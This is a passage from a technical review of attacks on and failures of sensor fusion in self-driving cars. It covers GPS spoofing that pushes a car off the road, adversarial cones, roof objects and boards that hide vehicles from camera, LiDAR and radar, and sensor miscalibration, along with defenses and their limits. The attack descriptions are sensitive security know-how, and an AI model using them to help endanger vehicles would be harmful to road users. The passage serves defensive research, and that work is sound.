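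The two studies can be reconciled. The 2020 analysis of causes used data from one real drive, where noise could have hidden a smaller effect of motion. Zhang and colleagues removed the noise, so their experiment isolates the effect of motion well but doesn't show how much motion matters compared with the two causes found earlier.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the attacks on an Apollo recording, with large position errors and a delay for the attacker's reaction time. FusionRipper shifted the position estimate far enough to take the car off the road in 59.5% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in 45.5%. An attack timed to acceleration or steady cruising reached 82.0% and 73.5%. FusionRipper's rates are far below the 84.3% and 74.2% that Shen and colleagues measured with tripled errors, so its success depends heavily on test conditions. Zhang and colleagues' highest rates, up to 100%,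 should also be read with caution, because they come from repeated attempts at the most favorable point of each drive.

The researchers' road test is stronger evidence than a replayed recording. A vehicle running Apollo 6.0 on a closed road hit the curb both on a straight stretch and in a turn. The vehicle traveled at only 1 to 4 m/s, and for legal reasons the researchers inserted the false positions into its data instead of broadcasting false GPS signals.

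### Checking the position against the lane markings

A camera can measure how far the car is from the lane markings without using GPS or the map. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) bases a defense called LD³ on this measurement. Driver-assistance systems already use lane detection to keep a car centered, but fully self-driving systems generally don't use it for positioning because it locates the car only within its lane.

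LD³ calculates the car's distance from the center of the lane twice, once from the camera and once from the filter's position on the map. Under attack the two move apart, because the car steers away from the false error. For each new camera result, LD³ updates a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + |difference| − 0.6)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds 0.1. In normal driving the two distances always differed by less than 0.6 m, so S stayed at zero. If the filter places the car 0.36 m to the right of center while the camera places it 0.36 m to the left, the difference is 0.72 m. S then rises to 0.12, which sets off the alarm before the car has touched a lane marking.

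LD³ detected all 562 attacks in tests on four KAIST drives, with no false alarms. The researchers chose the two constants because they worked best on those same drives, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it would be on new drives. LD³ also detected every attack without false alarms in a test on a separate night drive of about 25 km. In both tests, the researchers used recordings of normal driving to calculate what the camera would have measured under attack.

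### Stopping without a trustworthy position

Detecting the attack isn't enough to keep the car in its lane, because on a highway the car needs about seven seconds to stop and still has to steer during that time. In one comparison, the car braked as soon as LD³ detected the attack but kept steering by the filter's position estimate. On one of the highway drives, more than 75% of the attacks still pushed the car far enough to leave the road.

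LD³ therefore stops the car in its lane while combining the camera's position with the filter's in a second, simpler Kalman filter. It assigns more uncertainty to whichever source has recently placed the car farther from the center of the lane, since it can't rely on the sources' reported variances, which an attacker may influence. Suppose the filter's recent deviations add up to 4 m and the camera's to 1 m. LD³ divides each by their geometric mean, √(4 × 1) = 2, which gives uncertainties of 2 and 0.5. With these values alone, a single weighted average would give the camera 80% of the weight, but LD³ also mixes in the reported variances.

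With this method, the car stopped within its lane in every one of the recorded attacks. The team then tested LD³ on a vehicle-sized platform in a parking lot, at 2 and 4 m/s. The platform stopped within 0.1 m of the lane's center, while without LD³ it drifted more than 2 m before someone pressed the emergency stop. The platform got its lane positions from the map instead of a camera, so the test evaluated the stopping method more than the lane detection.

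An attacker who knows about LD³ could try to stay just below its alarm threshold. Shen, Luo and colleagues calculated that this could produce an error of up to 1.14 m on the local roads and 1.29 m on the highways, if the attacker could exploit rare errors in lane detection. Both are below the 1.3 m and 1.9 m they counted as leaving the road. The 2020 study had assumed narrower lanes and used 0.895 m for local roads, and by that standard the local-road attack would succeed.

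LD³ also needs lane markings, which many intersections lack. This rarely helps an attacker, who can't choose where a take-over happens. Only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts (0.8%) succeeded in places without markings. An attacker could also target the lane detection itself with a printed pattern on the road. In a simulation based on such attacks, LD³ kept the car in its lane, but the researchers did not test attacking position and lane detection at once.

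Even when LD³ works, it leaves the car standing in a traffic lane. Shen and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that an attacker could use a successful defense to immobilize a car this way. They also warned against simply adding the camera's position to the main filter, because a take-over could happen in the enlarged filter too.

### Other ways to detect false GPS

Comparing GPS with the motion sensors can fail to detect false GPS signals. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (Jung and Yoon, 2025) reports that an attacker who measures the vehicle's motion can inject false positions into a Kalman filter without triggering such a check. *Anomaly detection and secure position estimation* (2025) describes another attack that passes the chi-squared test and drives the car off the road.

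*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) concludes from FusionRipper and the 2025 attack that numerical consistency inside the filter may not be enough to detect spoofing. A careful attacker can make the false route match both the car's real motion and the road network. One alternative is to use several antennas to compare the directions the signals come from, since a single transmitter can't easily imitate satellites spread across the sky. The 2020 study notes that cryptographic signatures would prevent an attacker from fabricating signals, but not from recording and replaying real ones.

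### GPS spoofing of aircraft

Far more field evidence of GPS spoofing comes from aviation than from self-driving cars. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) counted 36,253 cases of GPS interference from January 2023 through September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026). Of these, 10,497 were spoofing, an increase of 375%, and the rest were jamming, which blocks the signal instead of falsifying it. A separate workgroup estimated that spoofing affected about 41,000 flights in one month of summer 2024. ICAO reported that interference can degrade or disable navigation and the systems that warn pilots of terrain. More recent figures from the airlines' trade body, IATA, cover signal loss from any cause, which Careen, in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, says has risen 60%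 since 2023. He adds that aircraft have other means of navigation, so they can still fly safely without GPS, and he asks governments to keep ground-based radio beacons as a backup. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the Federal Aviation Administration had identified spoofing as a threat but had not finished assessing the risk, and could not detect all such threats in real time.

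## Single objects that deceive several sensors at once

In the attacks described so far, at least one sensor kept working properly, and the benefits of fusion depend on that. An object that every sensor misses would defeat even an ideal fusion method, because it would have no correct detection to use.

### The independence argument

The argument that different kinds of sensor will rarely fail together has four premises:

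- Each sensor seldom misses an object that matters.
- The sensors' misses are independent, so a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely.
- The car responds to an object if either sensor detects it.
- Combining the sensors adds no errors of its own.

If two sensors fail independently, the probabilities of their failures multiply. Two sensors that each miss 1 object in 10,000 will both miss the same object about once in 100 million (1/10,000 × 1/10,000).

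Now suppose that 1% of each sensor's misses have a common cause that makes the other sensor miss the object too. The probability of a joint miss is then

0.01 × 0.0001 + (0.99 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.00000101

Suppose two sensors each miss an object once in 10,000 times. If their misses were independent, both would miss it once in 100 million times. If a common cause also makes both miss it once in a million times, the joint rate rises about a hundredfold, to about one in a million, and the common cause accounts for 99% of the joint misses. A third sensor of the same quality would lower the joint rate to one in a trillion if all misses were independent, but if the common cause affects it too, the rate stays at about one in a million.

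Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…?*, give a general version of this calculation. If each system fails with a small probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, both fail with probability

P ≈ ρp + p²

The correlation is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when they always coincide. A correlation of 0.01 gives the same one-in-a-million chance.

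They also measured correlations between the errors of neural networks, though not of car sensors. Pairs of networks classified the same small images of letters, animals or machines. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when the networks shared training data and 0.57 to 0.66 when they did not. At a correlation of 0.6, two networks that each fail once in 10,000 images fail together about once in 17,000, so the second adds very little. In a toy version of using different sensors, the networks saw a 3D digit from different directions. This lowered the correlation further, but not enough to make joint failures as rare as they would be with independent errors. Cameras, LiDAR and radar differ much more than these views do, so their errors may be less correlated.

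The assumption that each sensor rarely misses anything can also be wrong. *TransCAR* (2023) reports that radar missed 36% of the cars and 78% of the pedestrians in the nuScenes training data, because the radars have wide beams and a narrow vertical field of view and are mounted low. Even if radar's misses were independent of the camera's, these radars would detect only about 22 of every 100 pedestrians that the camera missed.

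### Mobileye's separate camera and radar-LiDAR systems

Mobileye, an Israeli driver-assistance and self-driving company, uses the independence argument in its safety case. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one driving on cameras alone and the other on radar and LiDAR alone. Each system builds a complete model of the surroundings, and a production car would carry both. Mobileye states on its safety page that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two systems' separate probabilities of missing it.

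*Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars—but there's a problem*, a 2018 Ars Technica article, examines the company's original figures. Mobileye argued that if each of two systems makes a serious error less than once in 30,000 hours, the two together should do so at most about once in a billion hours. Multiplying 30,000 by 30,000 gives 900 million, the average number of hours before both systems make an error in the same hour if their errors are independent. If 1% of the errors had a common cause, that average would fall to about 3 million hours.

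If the argument holds, testing would be much cheaper. Mobileye's 2020 *AV safety demands True Redundancy* puts the data needed to validate each system at tens of thousands of hours instead of millions. *True Redundancy* gives the same figure for separate systems but hundreds of millions of hours for a fused one.

The saving in test data depends on the two systems failing independently, which itself takes a lot of data to prove. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million trials takes about 300 million trials without a failure. Showing that each of two systems fails less than once in 10,000 takes only about 37,000 trials per system. But to multiply the two failure rates, Mobileye would also need evidence that the correlation between failures is no higher than about 1 in 10,000. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes roughly as much data as testing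 the whole system directly.

Mobileye argued in a 2017 white paper that different sensors make independent errors because they have different physical weaknesses. Bad weather affects cameras, while irrelevant metal objects confuse radar. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and LiDAR, but Mobileye expected the camera to miss objects and the LiDAR to report objects that weren't there. Ars Technica found this unconvincing and quoted the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who said that someone would have to demonstrate independence in practice. The point about fog is particularly weak, because LiDAR can miss real objects in fog too. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid also challenged the premise that combining the systems adds no errors, since combining them takes a good deal of extra code.

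Separate systems still have an advantage. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that a car designed to need all its sensors for one model of the world may be unable to continue when mud covers a camera lens. A car with two complete systems can continue using the other one. Separation also keeps a pattern that deceives the camera from corrupting the features that the radar-LiDAR system uses, but it doesn't protect against an object that deceives both systems.

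### A traffic cone that camera and LiDAR both miss

Changing an object's shape can affect both the camera image and the LiDAR scan, whereas a sticker changes its color but hardly affects the LiDAR scan. A dent in a traffic cone, for example, moves the LiDAR points that land on it and changes the cone's outline and shading in the camera image. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a white-box attack, MSF-ADV, that starts with a 3D model of an ordinary object and adjusts its surface by a few centimeters until the camera and LiDAR detectors both miss it.

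The tests used detectors from Apollo and Autoware, both late-fusion systems. Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when both detectors missed the object, because no rule for combining their outputs could then recover it. They digitally placed cones, benches and toy cars 7 m ahead of the vehicle in 100 KITTI scenes per object type. The detectors found the normal objects every time, but missed the altered toy cars in 91% to 97% of scenes and the altered cones and benches in all of them. Random dents of similar size hid a cone in only 8% of scenes.

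The physical tests were more limited, and none put a full-size object in front of both sensors. The researchers printed a full-size altered cube and recorded it with a LiDAR on a real vehicle. Apollo's older LiDAR detector found the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a normal cube. The researchers then lost access to the vehicle, so they tested both sensors on a miniature road, using a cone less than a sixth of its real size. The detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions and the normal cone at only one.

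In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal cone in all 100. Cao and colleagues did not test detectors that fuse the sensors inside a neural network. The most effective defense they tried, smoothing the sensor data, lowered the attack's success rate only to 66%.

The sensors worked in these tests. Laser pulses bounced off the cone and the camera photographed it, but the neural networks that interpreted the data did not detect an object. Two sensors can work on different physical principles and still share a weakness because both depend on networks that an attacker can optimize against.

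### An object on a car's roof

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, designed an object that makes MMF, a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR features, miss the car carrying it. They optimized both its shape and its colors and used the same object for every car in a dataset, whereas Cao and colleagues had optimized theirs separately for each scene. The tests were simulations on KITTI and on XENITH, a larger dataset from North American cities.

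An attack succeeded if it made the detector miss the car or report a new object that did not exist. The object always appeared in both sensors' simulated data, but the researchers varied which sensor's data they designed it to exploit.

| Detector | Design of the roof object | Success on KITTI | Success on XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | against LiDAR | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Camera-LiDAR fusion | random shape and colors | 7.6% | 9.2% |
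| Camera-LiDAR fusion | against LiDAR | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Camera-LiDAR fusion | against camera | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Camera-LiDAR fusion | against both | 34.7% | 49.8% |

Adding a camera protected the detector from an object designed to deceive the LiDAR, but exposed it to one designed to deceive the camera. On XENITH, an object designed to deceive both sensors was barely more effective than one designed to deceive the camera alone. This is weak evidence that both sensors failed together. It fits better with Cheng and colleagues' finding, from tests with printed patterns, that corrupted camera features can outweigh sound LiDAR features.

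Most successful attacks hid the car from the detector. In 4% of KITTI attacks and 12% of XENITH attacks, the detector reported a nonexistent object, sometimes far from the car. Tu and colleagues explain that the fusion step attaches image features to LiDAR points that project to nearby pixels, even if those points are much farther away. Features from the roof object can therefore end up on distant points.

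An object optimized on one dataset succeeded in only 17% to 18% of attempts on the other. Retraining the detector on such objects, with extra layers to suppress noise in the image features, lowered the attack's success rate on XENITH from 49.8% to 10.8% and reduced average precision by less than one percentage point. It was much less effective at preventing detections of objects that weren't there, whose rate fell from 11.8% to 7.5%. Tu and colleagues warn that this kind of training may not protect against attacks it did not include.

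### Two small boards that hide a car from three sensors

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a late-fusion system with LiDAR, camera and radar, using two boards totaling about a quarter of a square meter. A printed pattern on the boards disrupts the camera detector, and the boards are positioned to add or block LiDAR points in places that mislead the LiDAR detector. A metal surface reflects part of the radar signal away from the receiver, leaving the target car's echo too weak to pass the detection threshold.

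In road tests at two locations, drones held the boards near a parked car while the test vehicle approached from 30 m to 5 m. In a separate test, the researchers disguised boards as advertising and mounted them on the car. The table shows the share of frames in which each sensor's detector found the car. The last column shows the share in which at least one of the three detectors found it.

| Test | LiDAR | Camera | Radar | Any sensor |
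|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone test, no boards | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drone test, with boards | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Advertising test, no boards | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Advertising test, with boards | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – |

The system missed the car in 90% of frames even though it accepted a detection from any one sensor, the rule that makes the most of redundancy. With the drone-held boards in place, the sensors' separate miss rates were 96%, 93% and 100%. If the misses were independent, all three sensors would miss the car together in 89% of frames. This is close to the measured 90%, so the misses were nearly independent from frame to frame during the attack. They coincided because the boards raised all three miss rates at once. Measuring the sensors only in normal traffic would not reveal this risk.

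None of the sensors detected the car from more than 15 m away. At least one detected it in 5% of frames at 10 to 15 m and in 24% at 5 to 10 m. A tracker might discard such scattered detections as false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues fed the results into Apollo's planning software, the simulated vehicle hit the car at both locations, whereas it stopped 8 m short when the boards were absent.

The attack was white-box, and the researchers prepared the boards for chosen locations, so hiding an arbitrary car on an arbitrary road would be much harder. In simulations on 100 KITTI scenes with computer-generated radar signals, optimized boards hid the car 94% of the time, compared with 1% for boards in random positions. Ordinary clutter is therefore unlikely to have the same effect.

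The same simulations included a roof-object attack on camera-LiDAR fusion, like those Tu and colleagues studied. It lowered the camera's detection rate to 0.01 and the LiDAR's to 0.51, but radar still detected every car, so the attack never succeeded against the three-sensor system.

The boards also worked in simulation against six detectors that fuse data inside a neural network, reducing their detection rates from 1.00 to between 0.00 and 0.10. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each detector depended on each sensor by attacking the sensors one at a time. For BEVFusion, the LiDAR attack accounted for 81% of the total effect and the camera attack for 19%. For a late-fusion method, the shares were 37% for LiDAR, 35% for the camera and 28% for radar. A balanced system is harder to defeat through one sensor, but the boards attack all three. Retraining the late-fusion system's detectors to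 resist the boards reduced the attack's success rate from 94% to 50%.

### A phantom in both the image and the point cloud

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, studied whether an attacker could make a camera and a LiDAR both register the same nonexistent object. They proposed using two synchronized devices, one for each sensor, and simulated the effect on 400 KITTI scenes. In each scene, they inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into the image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR data. The detector reported the phantom in 342 scenes (85.5%), with a rate of 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

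The paper's experiment doesn't support its claim to provide the first quantitative evidence that false agreement between sensors can compromise fusion. The detector was PointPillars, which normally takes only LiDAR points as input, so a change to the image cannot affect its output. The paper describes a fusion step that first attaches image features to the points, as PointPainting does, but it doesn't identify an image network that supplied these features, and it reports using a pretrained PointPillars model. A caption also attributes one of the phantom detections to the injected LiDAR points alone.

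Khan and Hasan never altered only the image or only the LiDAR data, so even if image features did reach the detector, the experiment could not show that they mattered. The 85.5% is almost no evidence about fusion, because it may only measure how often a LiDAR detector finds a realistic cluster of points, as it should.

The idea is still plausible, because the frustum attack on LiDAR already works by placing false points where the camera shows a real car, and a fake image could take the real car's place. A better test would use a fused detector that usually rejects LiDAR phantoms, such as AVOD. It would compare false points alone with false points plus a matching image, to measure how much the false agreement contributes. A physical test would also have to show that an attacker can keep both signals aligned on a moving vehicle, which the simulation assumed.

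### More diverse sensors and natural common causes

Adding radar completely stopped the attack that used a rooftop object to hid cars from cameras and LiDAR, but it did not stop attacks that used boards designed to fool radar too. Each additional kind of sensor makes an attack harder because the same object must produce another physical effect, but multiplying the sensors' miss rates is still not a valid way to estimate how often they all fail together. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar, along with cameras and LiDARs that view the road from different positions. They expect radar to help but not to solve the problem, because an object's shape affects radar too.

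Using more than one detection method may also help. Mobileye describes detecting vehicles both by their appearance and by triangulation, which calculates distance from several cameras' views. Triangulation might still find a solid object in the lane when a network fails to recognize it, but the studies of deceptive objects did not test this.

Weather can make sensors fail together without an attacker. Suppose it rains heavily for 1% of driving time, and that each of two sensors then misses 1 object in 200, compared with about 1 in 20,000 the rest of the time. Each sensor's average is still 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the misses are independent within each kind of weather. The probability of a joint miss is then

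0.01 × 0.005² + 0.99 × 0.00005² ≈ 0.00000025

Both sensors miss the same object once in 4 million objects, 25 times the rate calculated from their averages, and nearly all these joint misses happen in the rain. Testing each sensor separately would therefore understate the risk, as with fog and snow in Ding and colleagues' simulations. Adding radar would help, but the same rain would also impair a second camera or LiDAR.

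If sensors share a power supply, its failure can shut them all down at once, however different they are. If the supply fails once in 100,000 hours, the car loses all the sensors connected to it at least that often, and connecting more sensors to it doesn't reduce that rate. The car can detect the loss if its computer still has power, but it also needs a way to stop safely without those sensors. Giving each sensor system its own supply removes this common cause, but the sensors are still exposed to the same rain.

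## Miscalibrated cameras and LiDARs

A fused result can be wrong even when every sensor works and nobody tampers with them. If the stored positions and angles of a camera and a LiDAR are slightly off, the system projects accurate LiDAR points onto the wrong pixels, and neither sensor's data look unusual.

### What calibration stores and why it drifts

The extrinsic part of a calibration relates two sensors to each other. It consists of a rotation R (three angles) and a translation t (three distances), which convert a point from the LiDAR's coordinates to the camera's:

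x_camera = R · x_LiDAR + t

The intrinsic part of the calibration describes each sensor on its own. For a camera, it includes the focal length and the image center, and for a LiDAR, the angle at which each beam leaves the sensor.

On production lines, manufacturers typically measure R and t in dedicated calibration rooms, according to *FAST-Calib* (2025). Both sensors observe a target of known size, such as a checkerboard, and software searches for the rotation and translation that line up the two views. *Improvement on LiDAR-Camera Calibration Using Square Targets* (Li, Gou and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for factories and after-sales service. Service centers need it because a repair that moves or replaces a sensor makes the old values invalid.

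Calibration values also drift on the road. In *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles*, Xia, Fadadu and colleagues (2024) at the self-driving company Aurora attribute this to vibration, knocks, temperature changes and wear. They found unnoticed sensor misalignment in many recordings from their own manually curated dataset.

### From one degree to the wrong pixel

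If the stored angle between the sensors is off by 1 degree, a point 50 m away shifts sideways by 50 × tan 1° = 0.87 m. A pedestrian is about 0.5 m wide, so all of the pedestrian's LiDAR points land on the background. PointPainting would then give those points the class scores of the road or a wall, and might give points on the wall the score for "pedestrian".

The table assumes a focal length of 1,140 pixels, the value that follows from an image 1,600 pixels wide and a 70-degree view.

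| Distance | Pedestrian's width in the image | Shift from a 1° rotation error | Shift from a 10 cm sideways error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 114 pixels | 20 pixels | 23 pixels |
| 21 m | 27 pixels | 20 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 50 m | 11 pixels | 20 pixels | 2 pixels |

A rotation error moves points near the middle of the image by about the same number of pixels at any distance, but distant objects cover fewer pixels, so the error affects them most. A translation error mainly affects objects close to the car.

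Trucks need to detect objects very far away because they take so long to stop. Xia and colleagues calculate that a rotation error of 5 milliradians, less than 0.3°, displaces a point 450 m away by 2.25 m, enough to put a vehicle in the wrong lane. They ignore translation errors, which they expect to be only a few millimeters.

### How much detection suffers

In *Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection*, Kårefjärds, Wozniak and colleagues (2023) randomly rotated or shifted the stored camera positions, up to a limit, and tested several ways of fusing features on nuScenes, using mAP as the score.

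| Fusion step | Aligned | Up to 10 cm | Up to 1 m | Up to 1° | Up to 3° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion's | 0.572 | 0.562 | 0.492 | 0.545 | 0.464 |
| Plain concatenation | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.417 | 0.465 | 0.374 |
| New design, ordinary training | 0.558 | 0.551 | 0.496 | 0.535 | 0.441 |
| New design, trained with misalignment | 0.563 | 0.571 | 0.539 | 0.559 | 0.494 |

BEVFusion's fusion step lost about 5% of its score when the calibration was off by up to 1°, and 19% when it was off by up to 3°. In a newer test, Narayanan and colleagues changed the camera angles and positions together. Without its alignment module, MambaFusion's nuScenes detection score (NDS) fell from 0.732 to 0.708 with errors of 0.5° and 5 cm, and to 0.679 with errors of 1° and 10 cm.

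These losses are moderate partly because most nuScenes objects are fairly close. On Aurora's long-range data, rotation errors of up to 1° caused far larger losses for SpotNet, a detector that relies on matching LiDAR points to the image. For vehicles 300 to 400 m away, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.734 to 0.250. On the Waymo dataset, where labels extend to about 85 m, errors of up to 5° lowered its score for 2D boxes only from 0.693 to 0.640.

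### Fixed matches, attention and training

Detectors differ in how strictly they rely on the stored calibration. PointAugmenting and plain concatenation give each LiDAR point the features of the one pixel it projects to, so if that pixel is wrong, the features are too. TransFusion projects only the centers of its LiDAR-based candidate objects into the image. An attention layer then learns which of the surrounding pixels to use. It multiplies its attention to each pixel by

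M = exp(−d² / (σr²))

where d is the pixel's distance from the projected center, r is the radius of a circle around the object's projected box, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. For a pedestrian 1.7 m tall at 50 m, r is about 20 pixels. A 1° error also shifts the center by 20 pixels, so with σ = 1 the pixels at the pedestrian's true center keep a weight of e⁻¹, or 37%. The layer can still find the pedestrian there, whereas a fixed match finds only background.

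*TransFusion* (2022), the paper that introduced the detector, compared the three methods by adding each to the same LiDAR detector, which scored 0.600 mAP on its own. The test shifted the sensors' relative position in the stored calibration by 1 m.

| Way of adding images | mAP, aligned | Loss at 1 m | Share of the images' benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 0.633 | 0.029 | 86% |
| PointAugmenting's method | 0.642 | 0.023 | 55% |
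| TransFusion's attention | 0.656 | 0.005 | 9% |

TransFusion gained the most from the images and kept nearly all of that gain, so its tolerance isn't just a result of using them less. But the test left out rotation errors, which are more serious at long range. Yu and colleagues also included rotation errors and found that TransFusion lost less than one percentage point on average. DETR3D, which has no LiDAR, was the most sensitive detector in their tests, probably because it uses the stored camera positions to look up 3D locations in the images.

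*From One to Many* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) also loosens the match by letting each LiDAR point collect features from several pixels around the projected one, at offsets that the network learns.

Training on misaligned data helps too. Kårefjärds and colleagues added slight misalignment in the last round of training, which raised their design's mAP under misalignment of up to 3° from 0.441 to 0.494 and slightly improved its score on aligned data. They also credit the design itself, but without this training it did worse than BEVFusion's fusion step at both 1° and 3°. They didn't train the other designs this way, so the advantage of theirs may have little to do with the design. In Aurora's tests, similar training raised SpotNet's score on misaligned data at 300 to 400 m from 0.250 to 0.718 and lowered its score on aligned data only from 0.734 to 0.726.

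### Which sensor moved

Turning a LiDAR 3° to the left on its mount changes the angle between it and the camera as much as turning the camera 3° to the right, but it can harm detection much more. Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026), in *FlowCalib*, tested four fused detectors, including BEVFusion and TransFusion, and found large losses in performance when the LiDAR had moved but only small ones when the camera had. The detectors take an object's position mainly from the LiDAR, so a turned LiDAR puts the whole scene in the wrong place. Kårefjärds and colleagues and Narayanan and colleagues changed only the camera's calibration in their tests, so their results probably understate the effect of a turned LiDAR.

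Comparing the two sensors can also miss the error completely. If a knock turns their shared bracket by 2°, they still agree with each other, but a vehicle 100 m ahead appears 3.5 m to the side, about the width of a lane.

### "Agreement Is Not Accuracy"

Calibration can make two sensors agree even when one of them is wrong. *Agreement Is Not Accuracy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied errors in a LiDAR's elevation angles, the angles above or below horizontal at which it emits its beams.

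Suppose a LiDAR reports every beam 5 milliradians (0.29°) too high, and someone calibrates it with a camera that faces forward. The software can make the two sensors agree by tilting the LiDAR's stored orientation down by 5 milliradians at the front. That tilt hardly changes the elevation of points to the side but raises points behind the car. At a distance of 50 m, LiDAR points are then correct in front, where the camera can check them, but 25 cm too high at the side and 50 cm too high behind.

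In less extreme cases, the stored translation absorbs part of the error too. Lee and colleagues measured this by building six identical rigs, machined to about 0.1 mm, so they knew each LiDAR's true position relative to its camera. Ordinary calibration was off by an average of 7.57 mm, mostly along the camera's line of sight. The error differed between LiDARs, although all six were the same model.

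Their remedy is to estimate the elevation error and the calibration together. Someone moves a checkerboard slowly through many positions, distances and tilts while both sensors record it. The software uses the camera to locate the board, calculates where each laser beam should hit it, and compares the brightness of the LiDAR returns with the printed pattern. It leaves out the LiDAR's distance readings so that errors in distance aren't mistaken for errors in angle. Each LiDAR gets one correction curve for its elevation angles across all recordings, while R and t can change between recordings. The board has to cover a wide range of directions, because over a narrow range an elevation error looks just like a tilt of the whole sensor.

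The correction used curves the researchers had estimated from other recordings and reduced the average position error from 7.57 to 3.04 mm. Each LiDAR's average correction was between −6.3 and +2.0 milliradians. The position errors are too small to matter on a road, but an angle error of 6.3 milliradians moves a point 50 m away by 32 cm.

The usual checks barely registered the correction. LiDAR points on the checkerboard moved by only about one pixel in the image, because the changes in R and t had been hiding the angle error. Another common check calibrates the LiDAR to two cameras, calculates the cameras' relative position from the two results, and compares it with a direct measurement. If T₁ and T₂ are the two calibrations and both contain the same error E, the error cancels:

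(T₁E)(T₂E)⁻¹ = T₁T₂⁻¹

In the experiment, the correction moved the LiDAR's estimated position by a median of 6.5 mm, but this check changed by only 0.003 mm.

Two further tests support the explanation. When the researchers swapped two LiDARs between rigs, using each LiDAR's own curve left errors of 2.14 and 1.24 mm, while using the curve of the LiDAR previously on that rig left 9.48 and 8.69 mm. The errors therefore came from the LiDARs, not from the cameras or mounts. The researchers also scanned walls and floors that they had not used for calibration and measured the angles between them. These angles don't depend on R or t, so they test the LiDAR by itself. Their average error fell from 0.453° to 0.343°, and 151 of 180 angles improved. The angles between walls and floors improved most when the rigs were upright, and the angles between walls improved most when the rigs were on their sides,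 as expected from an elevation error.

Lee and colleagues propose the checkerboard procedure as a practical way to inspect a LiDAR without a large calibration site. A corner with known angles is a useful independent test, and a camera can also help if it views a scene not used for calibration. On one of the separate structures, the correction reduced the mismatch between LiDAR and image at the edges of the floor from 5.31 to 3.22 pixels.

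The experiments used rigs at short range, not cars, and did not measure object detection. But the errors can be much larger in other sensors. One unit of another model, the Airy, needed corrections of 18.9 to 29.4 milliradians, or 1.1° to 1.7°, even with the manufacturer's angle corrections applied.

### Detecting miscalibration while driving

*Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025) trains a network only to detect whether a camera and a LiDAR are aligned, which takes less computing than measuring the error. The method projects the LiDAR points into the camera image to make a depth image, and two small networks extract features from the photograph and the depth image. Training makes the two images' features at each pixel similar when the calibration is right and different when it is wrong. A classifier then decides whether the sensors are aligned, in 26.5 milliseconds on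 a data-center GPU.

FlowCalib instead checks the LiDAR against the car's motion, without a camera. As a car drives straight ahead, parked cars and buildings should move straight backward in the LiDAR data. If the LiDAR has turned by 2°, they also seem to drift sideways, by 35 cm for every 10 m driven. The software estimates how each point moves between scans, and a neural network looks for such patterns. The method can reveal a turned LiDAR even when the camera has turned with it.

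Aurora's detector finds objects and also estimates the size of the misalignment, averaging those estimates over five seconds. All three studies introduced the errors in software.

| Detector | Smallest error counted as misaligned | Misalignments detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal or No Cal? | 0.5° or 4 cm | 98% or more | none in the test |
| Aurora's | just over 0.1° | 96.5% | 1.4% of alarms |
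| FlowCalib | 0.5° | 87% | 26% of aligned samples |

The network's record of no false alarms comes from one KITTI drive, where the "aligned" samples were off by at most 0.1° and 5 mm. Training also taught it to accept errors of up to 0.3° and 2 cm, and a 0.3° error shifts a point 50 m away by 26 cm. The network was not trained on errors in the camera's focal length and other intrinsic values, and it missed 7% to 12% of them.

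FlowCalib's false alarms are a serious problem because most LiDARs are aligned most of the time. If 1 check in 100 involved a misaligned LiDAR, only about 3% of its alarms would be real. It detected only 25% of errors in pitch alone (tilt up or down), compared with 96% for turns to the left or right. These results may be optimistic, because the tests used the dataset's labels to remove moving objects first.

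### Recalibrating on the road

Once a car has detected a misalignment, it could slow down, stop or try to correct the stored calibration values. Learned methods can correct them accurately on familiar sensor layouts. *BEVCALIB* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) reduced errors of up to 1.5 m and 20° to an average of 2.4 cm and 0.08° on KITTI. On the paper's own dataset, in which the sensors' relative positions vary, the remaining errors were 38 cm and 2.5°. If a car's sensors were only 1° out of alignment, a correction with a 2.5° error would make the alignment worse.

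Recalibration can also correct the wrong sensor. Tahiraj and colleagues point out that recalibration methods usually learn to adjust the LiDAR to match the camera. If the camera is the one that moved, the method assigns a false position to a correctly placed LiDAR.

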